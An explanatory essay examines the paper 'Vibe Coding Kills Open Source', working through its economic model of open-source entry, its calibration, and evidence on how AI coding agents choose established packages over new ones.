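# Why AI Choice of Software Packages Could Make New Open-Source Projects Harder to Launch: The Argument of "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source"

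## How new open-source projects find users, and what the paper says about them

Open-source software is code published under a licence that lets anyone use, copy and change it. Much of it comes as packages, also called libraries, which are reusable pieces of code that each do one job, such as drawing a chart or checking a password. A package that a program needs in order to run is called a dependency. Packages have dependencies too, and the chains get long. In *After the vibe-code revolution, who's going to pick up the garbage*, a July 2026 article for FT Weekend Magazine, Sam Learner writes that the Financial Times app relies on more than 2,000 packages.

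Each open-source package needs a maintainer to fix bugs, publish releases, write documentation and answer users, often without pay. Users get packages from a registry, a public catalogue from which one typed command downloads and installs the code. The registry for JavaScript, the programming language used in web pages, is npm, and the one for the language Python is PyPI. The source code is usually on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where anyone can read a project's code, report a problem (an "issue"), propose a change (a "pull request") or click a star to show approval.

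Programmers increasingly leave much of this to coding agents, AI systems such as Claude Code that write, run and change code over many steps and can install packages themselves. In vibe coding, the extreme form of this, a person tells the AI what they want and reads little or none of the code or of the packages it uses. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, January 2026) presents an economic model in which fewer developers start new open-source projects as more users work through an AI. The model attributes this decline to something other than AI systems sticking to packages that are already widely used.

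### One date library, chosen twice

Suppose a developer is building a booking site for a dental practice and wants to show each appointment in the patient's own time zone. Date arithmetic is easy to get wrong, partly because some countries change their clocks twice a year and others don't, so it makes sense to use a library. npm has two good ones in this example. The older library has been around for eight years and is used by thousands of other programs. The newer one came out last spring, is smaller, and correctly handles a time-zone case that the older one gets wrong.

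When the developer chooses personally, the search starts with a search engine or a colleague, and either can turn up the newcomer. The developer then opens the documentation of two or three candidates, where the newcomer's maintainer can make the case directly. One paragraph about the time-zone fault may settle the choice. Next, the developer makes quick checks, such as the date of the last release, the number of stars, the weekly downloads, and whether anybody answers the issues. Most of these favour the incumbent, although a long list of unanswered bug reports can lead the developer to choose the newcomer.

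Popularity counts such as GitHub stars may do less on their own to attract users than one would expect. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) reports a field experiment that gave Python packages on GitHub a low or a high dose of extra visible popularity and then tracked their downloads from PyPI. Among packages with smaller codebases, the high dose was associated with 44 more downloads in June and 15 fewer by October, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The October estimate ranges from 198 fewer downloads to 168 more, so a modest effect is still possible. But the results give maintainers of new projects little reason to count on stars alone to bring in users.

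Suppose the developer picks the new package, finds a bug a week later, and reports it as an issue. The maintainer now knows that someone depends on the package, what they use it for, and what is broken. The developer might also star the project, send a fix, or mention the package to the next person who asks, creating another place where strangers could find it.

In the other version, the same developer asks a coding agent for a booking page that shows appointments in local time. The agent lists the dependencies, installs them with npm, and builds the page. The date library's name appears briefly in a log. The developer never searches for a library, compares documentation or looks at the issues, so they have no chance to notice a new one. If a bug turns up later, the agent may write a few lines to work around it, and the maintainer never hears about it.

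A new library can still gain users when an AI agent chooses the packages. The developer may already know about the library and name it in the prompt. The agent may search the web before it decides, or the library may have been in the underlying model's training data. Miklós Koren, the paper's lead author, made a similar point in *Agentic Coding and the Economics of Open Source*, a Practical AI podcast episode of 2 April 2026. He said that developers with strong feelings about a library can still tell the agent to use it, but that they could in principle ask for a website without specifying anything else.

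Activity is also falling in some of the places where people used to hear about new libraries. Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, received more than 100,000 questions a month just before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. According to Learner, it received fewer than 1,500 in June 2026. In any of those old threads, someone could reply that a better library had just come out.

The old route was not a fair contest, though. A reader commenting on the technology site Hackaday objected that a person searching by hand would also end up with whichever libraries rank highest on Google, and that an AI's training data probably has much the same slant. The objection is reasonable, and it means an agent's choices should be compared with those of a busy developer using a search engine.

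### How uneven attention already was

In their January text, Koren and colleagues cite figures from GHTorrent and Libraries.io, two datasets on open-source projects. Of about 125 million repositories (project folders) on GitHub, 10.32 million, or roughly one in twelve, have ever received a star. Only 392,828 projects ever appear as a dependency of another project.

Koren and colleagues do not specify whether the last figure, 392,828, covers all of GitHub or only JavaScript, like the figures just before it. Out of all GitHub repositories, it is about one in 320. The JavaScript figures are 13.4 million repositories, of which 1.28 million have a star and 840,419 are on npm. If the 392,828 are also JavaScript projects, they make up about 3 percent of JavaScript repositories but nearly half of the published packages, which is much less gloomy. The choice of base matters because many repositories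 are homework, experiments and abandoned drafts that nobody meant others to build on, whereas a developer who publishes a package on npm has at least tried to share it.

Among projects that attract attention, a few get most of it. Koren and colleagues rank repositories by stars and find that the upper part of the ranking roughly follows a Pareto distribution, as city sizes and large fortunes do. In the top tenth of the ranking, the exponent is about 2.2, so doubling the star threshold leaves only about a fifth as many repositories above it. Across the whole sample, the exponent is about 1.1, and doubling the threshold leaves nearly half. They interpret the higher exponent at the top as a sign of stronger concentration, but a higher Pareto exponent normally means a thinner tail and therefore less concentration. Their estimates support great inequality overall, but not inequality that worsens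 towards the top.

Downloads are no more evenly spread in young categories of software. *ADK Arena* (2026) covers 51 frameworks for building AI agents, a product type only a few years old, and five of them account for more than 93 percent of downloads. LangChain, the largest, gets 233 million downloads a month, while Octotools, which has 1,400 stars, gets 60 downloads.

The same data show that attention and use are only loosely related. MetaGPT ranks second by stars, with 67,500, but has only 42,000 downloads a month. Anthropic's software kit has 3,300 stars and 103.8 million monthly downloads, because other packages pull it in as a dependency and few people look at it. A new project can therefore get attention without being used, or the reverse, so anyone who claims that new projects are "losing attention" has to specify whether fewer people are noticing them or fewer are using them.

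### The paper and its versions

The paper has four authors: Koren and Gábor Békés of Central European University, Julian Hinz of Bielefeld University and the Kiel Institute for the World Economy, and Aaron Lohmann, also of the Kiel Institute. All four began in international trade, and their model draws on that field by treating developers like exporting firms that differ in quality and compete for customers. Koren told Practical AI that the idea dates from late 2025, when social media filled up with vibe-coded apps offered for download. Koren wondered why anyone would download one when Claude Code could build the same thing to order in half an hour.

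That question raises a separate threat. A developer who has an agent write the date handling from scratch uses neither the new package nor the established one. The paper's model does not use this mechanism, and every user in it still picks an existing package.

The paper has changed since it first came out. Koren and colleagues posted the first version, dated 23 January 2026, to the preprint server arXiv that month. In February the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a network of economists, issued the paper as Discussion Paper 21145 with the same abstract. That abstract mentions no experiments, and the full January text reports none with coding models. The January text relies on an economic model, parameter values taken mostly from other studies, and some figures on industry trends.

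The experiments came later. On the April podcast, Koren described "a new part of the paper" that was still in progress. Seven AI models had listed the packages they would install for 100 websites, based on specifications that named no technology. In July, Learner reported on experiments with six coding models. Neither account explains the change from seven to six, but both broadly found that recommended packages gained downloads without a matching gain in human engagement.

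The paper's starkest conclusion is that open source "cannot survive widespread AI adoption" if developers' revenue depends entirely on direct engagement. That sentence was already in the January text, where it is based only on the model. Learner's article puts the conclusion immediately after the experiments, so a reader could easily think it is based on them.

### Fewer users, or less from each user

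A maintainer's total reward is the number of users multiplied by what each user brings on average, in money, reputation or job prospects. AI could lower either number, and each possibility gives a separate argument.

In the reward channel, maintainers gain less from people who reach a package through an AI, because those people do not read its documentation, see the link to the paid version, or report bugs. Developers who foresee this have less reason to start a project. The selection channel affects the number of users. If AI systems choose established packages, a new package gets fewer users than it would if people chose for themselves.

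The January model includes the reward channel but not the selection channel. In it, a user picks a package for its quality and its fit with the user's needs, and only then decides whether to use it directly or through an AI, so the AI plays no part in choosing the package. Packages differ only in quality, with no distinction between new and established ones, and the share of users who go through an AI is the same for all of them. Koren and colleagues also describe two channels, but theirs are productivity (AI makes software cheaper to build) and demand diversion, which is their name for the reward channel.

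The abstract of "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" opens by describing an agent that builds software by "selecting and assembling" open-source packages, and the introduction adds that the human developer may not know which packages were used. Anyone who reads only these passages will mistakenly expect a model of biased package selection.

Hackaday wrote in its summary of the paper that vibe coding replaces the "more organic selection process" for libraries with whatever was most prevalent in the training data. That may well be true, but the claim is Hackaday's, not the paper's. Hackaday also attributes to the paper a warning that starting a new open-source project becomes "significantly harder".

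Other outlets stayed closer to the text. Slashdot's *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* defines vibe coding as letting agents select packages, but describes the core problem as growing usage and shrinking engagement. Masiero's *Vibe Coding endangers the material basis for open-source projects*, for the German site heise, also centres on lost interaction, but according to its subheading, the study recommends that open-source software be available only for a fee. The January text does not recommend this; its best-known proposal is that AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers. 404 Media's *Vibe Coding Is Killing Open Source Software, Researchers Argue* put the worry about newcomers near the top, including the question of who will produce the next Linux if the maintainers of small projects give up.

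Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for styling web pages, shows that a project can benefit from the selection channel and still lose through the reward channel. It is an established project, and according to Koren on Practical AI, nearly all the models in the experiment recommended it. Yet its creator reports that revenue has fallen by close to 80 percent, because sales of the paid product depended on people visiting the website. The reward channel alone would hurt established projects along with new ones, while the selection channel alone would benefit established projects by shifting users to them from new ones.

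The two also interact, because agents' preferences reduce the maintainer's reward only when the users they bring have some value to the maintainer. Suppose 1,000 developers would have picked the new date library by hand, each worth one unit of reward to its maintainer, and 700 of them now go through an agent. If those 700 bring no reward, the maintainer is left with 300 units. If the agents then send half of the 700 to the incumbent, the newcomer loses 350 users, but the maintainer still has 300 units. If each user who came through an agent were instead worth half a unit, the 700 would bring 350 units, and losing half of them would reduce the reward by 175.

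The most pessimistic form of the reward argument holds that AI-mediated users are worthless to a project. If that is true, the maintainer loses no reward when agents choose other packages, so the selection argument doesn't apply to that reward.

### What "harder to launch" could mean

Hackaday's "significantly harder" covers at least four different claims, and the evidence does not push them all the same way.

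The paper suggests that AI makes new projects easier to build. Koren told Practical AI that he expects AI to ease many of the chores that used to put people off sharing a small idea, such as picking a licence, uploading the code and writing documentation for users who will ask questions. That by itself should produce more packages. It is less certain how much easier it becomes to produce a finished, usable project. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) finds that large gains in coding shrink on the way to actual releases, because human work elsewhere in the process holds things up. Across four app marketplaces, it finds a moderate rise in new apps and no rise in total use. Apps aren't libraries, but if the pattern carries over, easier building creates another problem, because more newcomers will be dividing the same amount of use.

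The selection channel is one way that new projects become harder to find. The date library had this problem when the agent chose the package. It would have a milder form of the problem if developers still chose packages themselves but had fewer forums to read and more rival packages to sift through. The January model leaves out this problem because its users see every package and know how good each one is, so a good newcomer cannot go unnoticed.

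A project could also be less rewarding once people use it, and this is the only one of the four possibilities that follows from the model. The reward doesn't have to be money. Before becoming a journalist, Learner released a free tool that traces the path of water down a river system. It drew more viewers than all of Learner's FT stories combined, and Learner credits it with leading to the job. A large human audience can impress an employer. A developer whose package runs inside a million programs through automated installs surely has something to show an employer too, but it is less clear how much that would help, and much of the argument depends on it.

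Finally, contributors could be harder to recruit. Maintainers tend to start as users who fixed something small, learned the code and stayed. Learner's interviews suggest that this path is failing at established projects, where people now submit AI-written changes without learning anything about the code. Steve Ruiz, who created the whiteboard tool tldraw, stopped accepting outside contributions in January 2026.

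Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, remembers plenty of worthless submissions from before AI, including some from people who had only run a spellchecker over the documentation, so the problem now is partly that there are more of them. A project with forty users has the opposite problem, because nobody sends it anything. It may also need less help than it once did. Ruiz asked why anyone would want someone else to write the code if writing it is the easy part, and a lone founder with a good agent might well agree. But the project needs help again when the founder loses interest and somebody else has to understand it well enough to take over. The January model cannot account for this because it assumes each package is the work of a single developer.

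## Why the paper's model predicts fewer new projects

A developer in the January model first decides whether to build a project, then whether to release the finished code as open source. Koren and colleagues call the number of developers who build something "entry" and the later release "sharing". Both decisions depend on how many users a project is likely to attract.

### Users, developers and the bar for release

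The model has a fixed number of users, each of whom picks one package. A package's value to a user depends on its quality (q), how well it suits that user's needs, and a convenience factor (u) that is the same for every package and that AI will later raise. Because needs differ, users don't all pick the highest-quality package. The chance that a user picks a particular package is proportional to q^σ, where σ (sigma) measures how readily users swap one package for another. Koren and colleagues set σ at about 1.5, so a package twice as good as another attracts about 2.8 times as many users.

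Users also benefit from variety, since having more packages makes it more likely that one fits their needs. Their average benefit, or welfare, equals the average quality of released packages, times u, times the number of packages raised to the power 1/σ. At σ = 1.5, halving the number of packages with nothing else changed would reduce welfare by 37 percent.

In the model, developers pay a cost, Φ (phi), to build a project before they know how good it will be. The paper draws on trade models in which a firm likewise invests in a product before learning whether it is good enough to export. Project quality follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, so the chance that a project's quality exceeds x is x^−γ. With γ (gamma) set at 3, one project in eight has a quality above 2, and one in 27 has a quality above 3.

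After seeing a project's quality, the developer can release it at a further cost of τ (tau), which covers packaging, documentation and ongoing maintenance. Each user brings the developer a reward of π (pi), so the developer releases the project only if π times the number of users at least covers τ. Better projects get more users, so developers release only those above a certain quality threshold. Because quality follows a Pareto distribution, the average quality of released packages is a constant multiple of that threshold, about 1.6 with these values.

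Developers keep entering until the expected reward from a new project, minus the cost of releasing it, is just equal to the cost of building it. On average, then, nobody comes out ahead, and all the reward that users generate goes to cover either building or releasing. With γ at twice σ, as in the paper's calibration, the split is half and half. Koren and colleagues don't set out this bookkeeping, but it follows from their equations and makes the theorems much easier to see:

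- The number of released packages is half the total reward divided by τ.
- The number of projects built is half the total reward divided by Φ.

In the paper's model, lower development costs do not increase the number of released packages. More developers enter, but the extra competition for a fixed number of users raises the quality threshold for release. When package quality follows a Pareto distribution, these two effects cancel exactly.

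The last part of the model is a feedback loop. Developers build new software partly out of existing packages, so Φ depends on how useful those packages are. The model sets the share of existing software in making new software, β (beta), at one third, and labour makes up the rest. When the stock of packages becomes 1 percent more useful, building costs fall by about a third of a percent. This draws in more developers, who improve the stock further. The loop also runs in reverse. A 1 percent cut in reward per user reduces entry by 1.25 percent, because the remaining developers have less to build on.

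### What AI changes

AI enters the model only after a user has chosen a package. The share of users who then use the package through an AI (v) depends on how productive AI-mediated use is compared with direct use (ζ) and how readily people switch between the two (θ). If both are equally productive, half the users choose each. When θ is 3, AI-mediated use has to be about a third more productive than direct use for v to reach 70 percent, the value in Koren and colleagues' numerical example.

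The AI route makes every package more useful, so u rises. At v = 0.7 and θ = 3, u rises by 49 percent, which directly lowers building costs by about 12 percent. This is the only way AI makes new projects cheaper in the model.

The paper's Assumption 3, the "traditional business model", is that maintainers get no reward from users who go through an AI. If v is the share of users who do, the average reward per user falls to (1 − v) of its old level. For example, if 70 percent of users go through an AI, the average user brings the maintainer 30 percent of what they used to. In Learner's article, Koren asked why a developer who wants to be popular among humans should write something that only machines use. Whether the assumption fits maintainers' experience is an empirical question, and it is taken as given in the model.

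The paper's short-run theorem covers the case where developers build with AI but users still deal with packages directly. In its long-run theorem, users also go through an AI, and reward per user falls. The table applies both theorems with v = 0.7, β = 1/3, γ = 3, σ = 1.5 and θ = 3, starting from an invented 1,000 projects built, of which developers release 200. The figures are calculated here from the paper's formulas and are not reported by Koren and colleagues. The column with entry held fixed is an intermediate step added to separate the decision to release from the decision to build.

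| | Before AI | Only developers use AI | Users do too, entry held fixed | Users do too, entry adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects built | 1,000 | 1,162 | 1,000 | 258 |
| Packages released | 200 | 200 | 60 | 60 |
| Release threshold and average quality (index) | 100 | 105 | 149 | 95 |
| Cost of building a project (index) | 100 | 86 | 100 | 116 |
| User welfare (index) | 100 | 105 | 100 | 64 |
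| Users of a released project of given quality (index) | 100 | 93 | 183 | 359 |
| Reward to that project (index) | 100 | 93 | 55 | 108 |

When only developers use AI, entry rises by 16 percent and the number of released packages does not change. Demirer and colleagues find a larger effect on building, with the latest tools raising the number of projects by 50 percent, but their count also includes projects that nobody would release as a package.

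In this case, a smaller fraction of finished projects meets the threshold for release. Koren and colleagues connect this to complaints about "AI slop", citing the growing volume of code uploaded to public repositories and the fabricated security reports sent to cURL, a widely used data transfer tool. Neither example closely matches a project that goes unreleased, because the repository code is already public and the security reports aren't projects.

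"Short run" is also a slightly misleading name. In both this theorem and the long-run one, developers have already finished entering and leaving, so the two differ in who uses AI, not in how much time has passed. It is hard to see when the short-run case would apply to libraries, because the people who use a date library are themselves developers. Koren and colleagues write that the "consumer" in their model is often a programmer putting together a custom program from existing packages. A programmer who starts building with an agent will probably, at about the same time, stop reading the documentation of the packages it installs.

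In the long-run case, entry falls by 74 percent. The total reward drops to 30 percent of its old level, so developers release only 30 percent as many packages. That reward must also cover the cost of building projects, which has risen by 16 percent per project, so entry falls slightly further than releases. If reward fell and AI did not raise productivity, entry would fall by 78 percent. The productivity gain, the only benefit of AI in the model, reduces the fall to 74 percent.

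User welfare falls by 36 percent even though AI makes every package 49 percent more convenient. The loss of variety alone would cut welfare by 55 percent, and average quality also falls by 5 percent. The loss of variety also raises building costs. AI makes each package easier to build with, but there are so many fewer packages that the whole stock is less useful to a developer than before AI.

### Fewer projects, but more users for each

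The bottom two rows of the table show that a released project of given quality ends up with about 3.6 times as many users as before and 8 percent more reward, which is hard to reconcile with the headlines. Each user brings less reward, but most of the competing projects have gone, so the fixed number of users is divided among fewer projects. The model therefore predicts that fewer people will start a project, not that each new project will struggle to find users.

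Launching is also no harder for someone who has already built something. In the example, the share of finished projects that developers release rises from 20 percent to 23 percent in the long run. Hackaday's statement that starting a project becomes "significantly harder" fits the model only loosely. Building costs are 16 percent higher, but most of the missing developers stay away because the total reward can no longer support as many of them.

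A real newcomer might never get those extra users. The long-run theorem compares two settled states, one with AI and one without, and every package in each exists because its developer expected to cover the cost. Actual established packages are already built. Their maintainers can't recover the building cost, and if they lose interest, the code usually stays on npm or PyPI, where people and agents can keep installing it. A new date library released next year will face nearly all the rivals it would have faced anyway, while each user may already be worth less. Its situation is closer to the column with entry held fixed, in which a project's reward falls by 45 percent, and it could be worse, since even that column assumes that 70 percent of the packages have disappeared. The transition could therefore be considerably harder on newcomers than the long-run result suggests, though the model can't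 show this because it has no old packages.

The same column helps explain a contradiction in the paper's introduction. Koren and colleagues write that AI-mediated use "raises the quality threshold for sharing", and in the next sentence that the average quality of released packages falls. Both can't be true of the same equilibrium, because average quality is a fixed multiple of the threshold. With entry held fixed, a project needs more users to cover the cost of release, so only the better ones are worth releasing and the threshold rises by 49 percent. Then developers stop entering, competition for users eases, and the threshold falls to 5 percent below where it started. In the long-run theorem, the threshold and average quality fall together. The introduction seems to combine the threshold from one stage with the average quality from another.

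In the model's final state, the quality threshold for new projects is slightly lower, but there are far fewer attempts to meet it. The missing projects are of every quality, including some that would have been excellent. A rising threshold, by contrast, would squeeze out small or middling projects while excellent ones survived.

### The "business-stealing" explanation

The introduction also explains the fall in welfare in a way that doesn't fit the theorems. Koren and colleagues attribute it to a "business-stealing externality". A new package draws users away from existing ones, and its developer doesn't consider that this reduces the engagement other maintainers depend on.

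The model includes business stealing. With a fixed number of users, every user a new package gains is one that another package loses. But on its own, business stealing leads to too many new projects, because each developer ignores some of the harm their entry does to others. If it were the dominant force, having fewer new projects would be good for everybody.

In the paper's first theorem, by contrast, there is too little entry even without AI, as long as developers receive less than the full value they create for a user. The proof is closer to a sketch, but the conclusion holds with the paper's numbers. Koren and colleagues put total building costs at about 0.1 percent of the value that users get. Suppose users get 1,000 units of value and building costs 1 unit. By the paper's formulas, a 1 percent rise in entry then gives users about 3.3 more units and costs less than 0.01 of a unit to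 build, so the harm from business stealing is trivial by comparison.

Welfare falls in the long-run theorem because developers already captured only a small share of the value they created, and AI-mediated use reduces that share further. If the cause were business stealing, in which new packages take users from old ones, it would make sense to discourage competing packages. The first theorem instead supports paying developers more or making packages cheaper to build.

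### How much the calibration matters

Koren and colleagues took their parameter values from various sources, some of them unrelated to open source. They say that no direct estimate of σ exists for open-source packages, so they base theirs on a 2005 study by Clements and Ohashi of how the variety of video games affected demand for consoles in the United States between 1994 and 2002. They treat this estimate as an upper bound because they expect packages to be harder to swap than games.

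The paper's value for β, one third, is near the top of the range of 0.03 to 0.36 that studies of firms' output give for the contribution of software and other intangibles. The value of γ comes from the distribution of GitHub stars, whose exponent in the model is the ratio of γ to σ. The paper uses an exponent of about 2, close to its estimate for the top tenth of the ranking. The value of θ comes from experiments in which AI coding assistance raised productivity by 26 to 56 percent.

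The prediction about entry depends little on the calibration's precise values. In the long run, entry falls to (1 − v)^k of its old level, where k = 1 + β(1/σ − 1/θ)/(1 − β/γ). The leading 1 comes from the assumption that reward falls to (1 − v) of its old level. The calibration affects only the second term, which adds just 0.125 in the worked example. Koren and colleagues assume that θ is larger than σ, which makes k greater than one, so entry falls by more than the reward does.

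Entry would fall even without that assumption. If θ is smaller than σ, k drops below one but stays positive for every combination of values the model otherwise allows. The next table, again calculated here from the paper's formulas, shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Change from the worked example | Entry | User welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | −74% | −36% |
| Existing software matters more in building (β = 2/3) | −79% | −40% |
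| People switch to AI more readily (θ = 4) | −75% | −43% |
| Quality more unequal (γ = 1.62, from the full sample of stars) | −75% | −40% |
| Packages much easier to swap (σ = 4, γ = 8) | −69% | +11% |
| Only 29% of users go through an AI (v = 0.29) | −32% | −12% |
| AI-mediated users bring half as much as direct users | −32% | +14% |

The first column barely changes until the last two rows, which vary how far the reward falls. To dispute the prediction about entry, it is therefore more useful to examine what an AI-mediated user brings to a maintainer than to examine video games. The paper's "vibe discount", ρ (rho), is the fraction of a direct user's value that is lost when the user goes through an AI. Assumption 3 sets it at 1. If it is one half instead, entry falls by less than half as much, but keeping entry at its old level would require a much smaller discount.

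The effect on user welfare, however, depends heavily on σ. In the long-run theorem, welfare falls only if θ is larger than σ, meaning that people switch more readily between direct and AI-mediated use of one package than between two packages. Koren and colleagues find this plausible because both routes lead to the same code. This is plausible for a date library and a charting library, but a newcomer and an incumbent that do the same job may be very easy to swap, and that is the pair that matters when a new project launches. With σ at 4, entry still falls by 69 percent, but users end up better off because the many packages they lose were close copies of each other.

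The experiments behind θ also tested an older kind of tool. Demirer and colleagues find that autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines of code, raised coding activity by 40 percent, and that the cumulative effect reached 180 percent with autonomous agents. For a given share of AI-mediated users, a bigger productivity gain implies a lower θ. If the gain from AI-mediated use were 180 percent, θ would be about 1.2, which is below σ. User welfare would rise by 29 percent, while entry would fall by 67 percent. The 50 percent rise in projects is arguably a better measure of what people get done, and it implies a θ of about 3, in line with the paper. Still, the method is so crude that the sign of the effect on users is much less certain than the sign of the effect on entry.

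Koren and colleagues write in their conclusion that average quality declines once the vibe discount exceeds σ/θ, which is 0.5 in the worked example. That is correct when AI-mediated use is just beginning, but by the time 70 percent of users go through an AI, the tipping point under the paper's formulas is about 0.65. Welfare also starts to fall at that point, which is why users in the last row of the table are better off even with a third fewer new projects. A drop in launches is therefore not by itself evidence that users are losing out.

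### What the model holds fixed

The model's assumption of a fixed number of users deserves more attention than it gets, because the result depends so heavily on total reward. Under that assumption, v, the AI-mediated share of use, can rise only if people who used to read the documentation stop doing so. In reality, it can also rise because AI lets new people build software. Suppose a package has 300 direct users, and 700 newcomers to programming start using it through an agent. The AI-mediated share is now 70 percent, but the maintainer still has all 300 direct users and receives the same reward as before. Putting the measured share into the formula would wrongly give a 70 percent loss, because the actual loss depends on how many direct users have left.

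The paper's evidence on AI adoption doesn't settle how many users packages lose. It includes an estimate that AI wrote roughly 29 to 30 percent of the Python functions contributed by American programmers at the end of 2024. That is a share of code, and a programmer who lets an AI write a third of the functions may still read every package's documentation. Koren and colleagues also say that AI use went from near zero to a majority within two years. The estimate doesn't support that claim, though their remark that Anthropic's chief executive put the share of AI-written code there at 70 to 90 percent comes closer. AI use has grown a lot since 2024, so the lower figure is a poor guide to the present, but a higher share of code still wouldn't show how many users were lost.

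In the model, the cost of releasing a project, τ, is also the same before and after AI. This is surprising because τ includes documentation and packaging, chores that Koren told Practical AI he expects AI to ease. If τ fell by 70 percent along with the reward, developers in the worked example would again release 200 packages, but out of only 300 built. Average quality would be a third lower, and users would be exactly as well off as before AI.

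But τ also includes maintenance, and AI can add to that work. Learner reports that in January Daniel Stenberg, who runs cURL, announced the end of its reward programme for security reports because AI-written reports were wasting time and energy. Depending on which effect is larger, the number of new packages could fall by much less than the model predicts, or by more.

"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" gets the sign of τ's effect wrong at one point. It states that entry rises when sharing becomes more expensive (a higher τ), but under the formula just above that statement, entry falls. With the paper's values, halving τ would raise entry by about 9 percent and double the number of releases.

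The model also assumes that AI lowers building costs only by making existing packages easier to use, so the amount of human labour in a project changes only a little. But Whitacre (2026), in *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, describes how Steve Faulkner of Cloudflare rebuilt Next.js, a large framework for making websites, in a week. In the worked example, entry would return to its old level if agents cut the labour cost of a typical project by 84 percent on top of the effect already in the model.

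That may be achievable for writing code, but less so for deciding what to build and checking that it works. Either way, the number of released packages would stay 70 percent lower, because in this model it doesn't depend on how much work building takes. People would build as much as before but leave most of it unreleased.

### Criticism and admitted gaps

No economist seems to have published a technical critique of the model yet. Whitacre, who worked at the software company Sentry when writing the essay and is involved in two schemes for funding open source, objects to the premise. Whitacre argues that vibe coding kills open source only if "open source" means one business model, in which a company gives away its code and sells something to the people who visit its documentation. While accepting that the threat to companies such as the one behind Tailwind is real, Whitacre regards open source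 as a way for a community to develop software, closer to a gift than to a market.

The objection is only partly right, because Koren and colleagues include reputation and job prospects in π. A maintainer who never sells anything still fits the model if the work is worthwhile because of its users. The objection is stronger for developers who have other reasons to build. If someone writes a date library because a dental practice needs one, that need already justifies the work, however many readers the project gets. Publishing it may take an afternoon, and the developer has no obligation to maintain it. The model leaves out such developers, and if they start a large share of new projects, entry will fall by less than the theorem predicts.

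Whitacre also points to OpenClaw, a vibe-coded project by Peter Steinberger that became the 14th most popular on GitHub within three months. OpenClaw shows that a project written mostly by AI can attract people, but one success is weak evidence against a prediction of fewer projects, particularly in a model where a few projects always attract most of the users. OpenClaw also drew a large human following, with dozens of meetups planned, so Steinberger was getting plenty of the engagement that AI-mediated users don't provide in the model.

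Koren and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in their model. It leaves out companies that sell the same software to many clients and can charge for access directly, and they cite a market report in which large enterprises accounted for more than 69 percent of spending on open-source services in 2022. A maintainer with customers like these loses less when fewer people visit the documentation, but new projects rarely have such customers. The model also leaves out most network effects, such as the tutorials and answered questions that build up around a popular package. Koren and colleagues expect these effects to speed up the decline. Network effects would also put a new project at a disadvantage from the start, with or without AI.

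Packages in the model differ only in quality, and of the limitations the paper admits, this one matters most for new projects. Koren and colleagues note that some packages are infrastructure, which many programs depend on and few people look at, while others are applications that people use and see every day. They accept that AI could benefit some of these packages and harm others, but they don't discuss whether its effects could also depend on how established a package is.

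Evidence from an early AI tool suggests that this matters. *Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software* (Batikas, 2026) studied packages that exist in both Python, which the autocomplete tool GitHub Copilot fully supported, and R, which it did not. After Copilot became widely available, the number of new projects adopting a Python package as a dependency rose only for the quarter of packages that already had the most dependents. The model in "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" cannot represent this pattern.

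## Which packages AI systems choose, and why

Batikas's finding matches the selection channel's prediction, but it concerns an early autocomplete tool. Today's agents can read documentation and search the web, so they may choose packages differently. Whether they do depends partly on what causes any preference for established packages.

### How a preference for incumbents can arise

Language models learn to write code by predicting the next piece of text in a vast number of examples, many of them public code from GitHub. Suppose 90 percent of the date-handling examples in the training data import an old library and 10 percent import a new one. A model that reproduced those proportions would pick the new library one time in ten.

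A setting called temperature can make the imbalance worse. It controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely option. Below a temperature of 1, the model picks the most likely option more often than that option's share of the examples. At 0.6, the new library's share falls from 10 percent to about 2.5 percent, and at zero the model never picks it. When developers choose for themselves, a new library that one in ten of them likes gets a tenth of the users, but ten developers who ask the same model may all get the same answer.

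A package released after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, has no examples in that data. A model with a January cutoff, for instance, can't recall the name of a date library released that spring. Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, tested six models released between four and eleven months after their cutoffs, and people keep using a model for some time after its release. Packages released shortly before the cutoff also have few examples, because hardly anyone had published code that used them by then.

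AI companies then train the model further, on answers that people rate highly and on programming tasks that a computer can mark by running tests. Rewarding code that passes tests would favour packages the model already handles well, but a company that picks recent, well-regarded projects as its examples could move the model towards a newer package still rare in public code. Companies rarely disclose what they train on, so outsiders mostly have to infer it from what the models do.

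The product built around a model also affects which packages the AI chooses. A coding tool comes with instructions the user never sees, connectors to particular services, and sometimes starter templates. If a template already includes a styling package, that choice is made before the user types anything. Amplifying, a company that advises makers of developer tools, analysed leaked code from Claude Code and listed the outside vendors it refers to. Amplifying also found that OpenAI's Dots agent defaults to OpenAI's own platform.

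Users can add their own standing instructions, such as telling the agent to reuse existing libraries where it can. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) proposes a study of whether agents with such an instruction repeatedly choose the same library when none is specified.

### Working well with a package, and choosing it

Models may also get better results with familiar tools. This is separate from which tools they choose, since a model can use a new package well when told to and still never suggest it.

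The best-known evidence on success rates comes from *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. (The Matthew effect is the tendency of the rich to get richer.) The researchers asked five models to solve 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, in each of nine languages. LeetCode automatically marked the resulting 135,495 programs. DeepSeek-V3, the strongest of the five models, solved 79.8 percent of the problems at the first attempt in Python, but 24.3 percent in Erlang and 20.8 percent in Racket, two languages with few users. Many of the failed programs weren't valid code. For example, 2,824 of the 3,011 Erlang programs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote did not compile.

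Models' success rates track a language's popularity less closely than the title suggests. Gu and colleagues also class Go and Rust as less popular, yet DeepSeek-V3 solved 76.8 percent of the problems in Go and 71.2 percent in Rust, against 67.8 percent in C. They report an average gap of 44.8 percentage points between popular and less popular languages for this model, but the pass rates they list give an average gap of 28 points, nearly all of it due to Erlang and Racket. Perhaps models need a certain amount of public code before they can use a technology properly, and extra code beyond that helps much less. If so, a new project's prospects depend on how quickly it can reach that amount.

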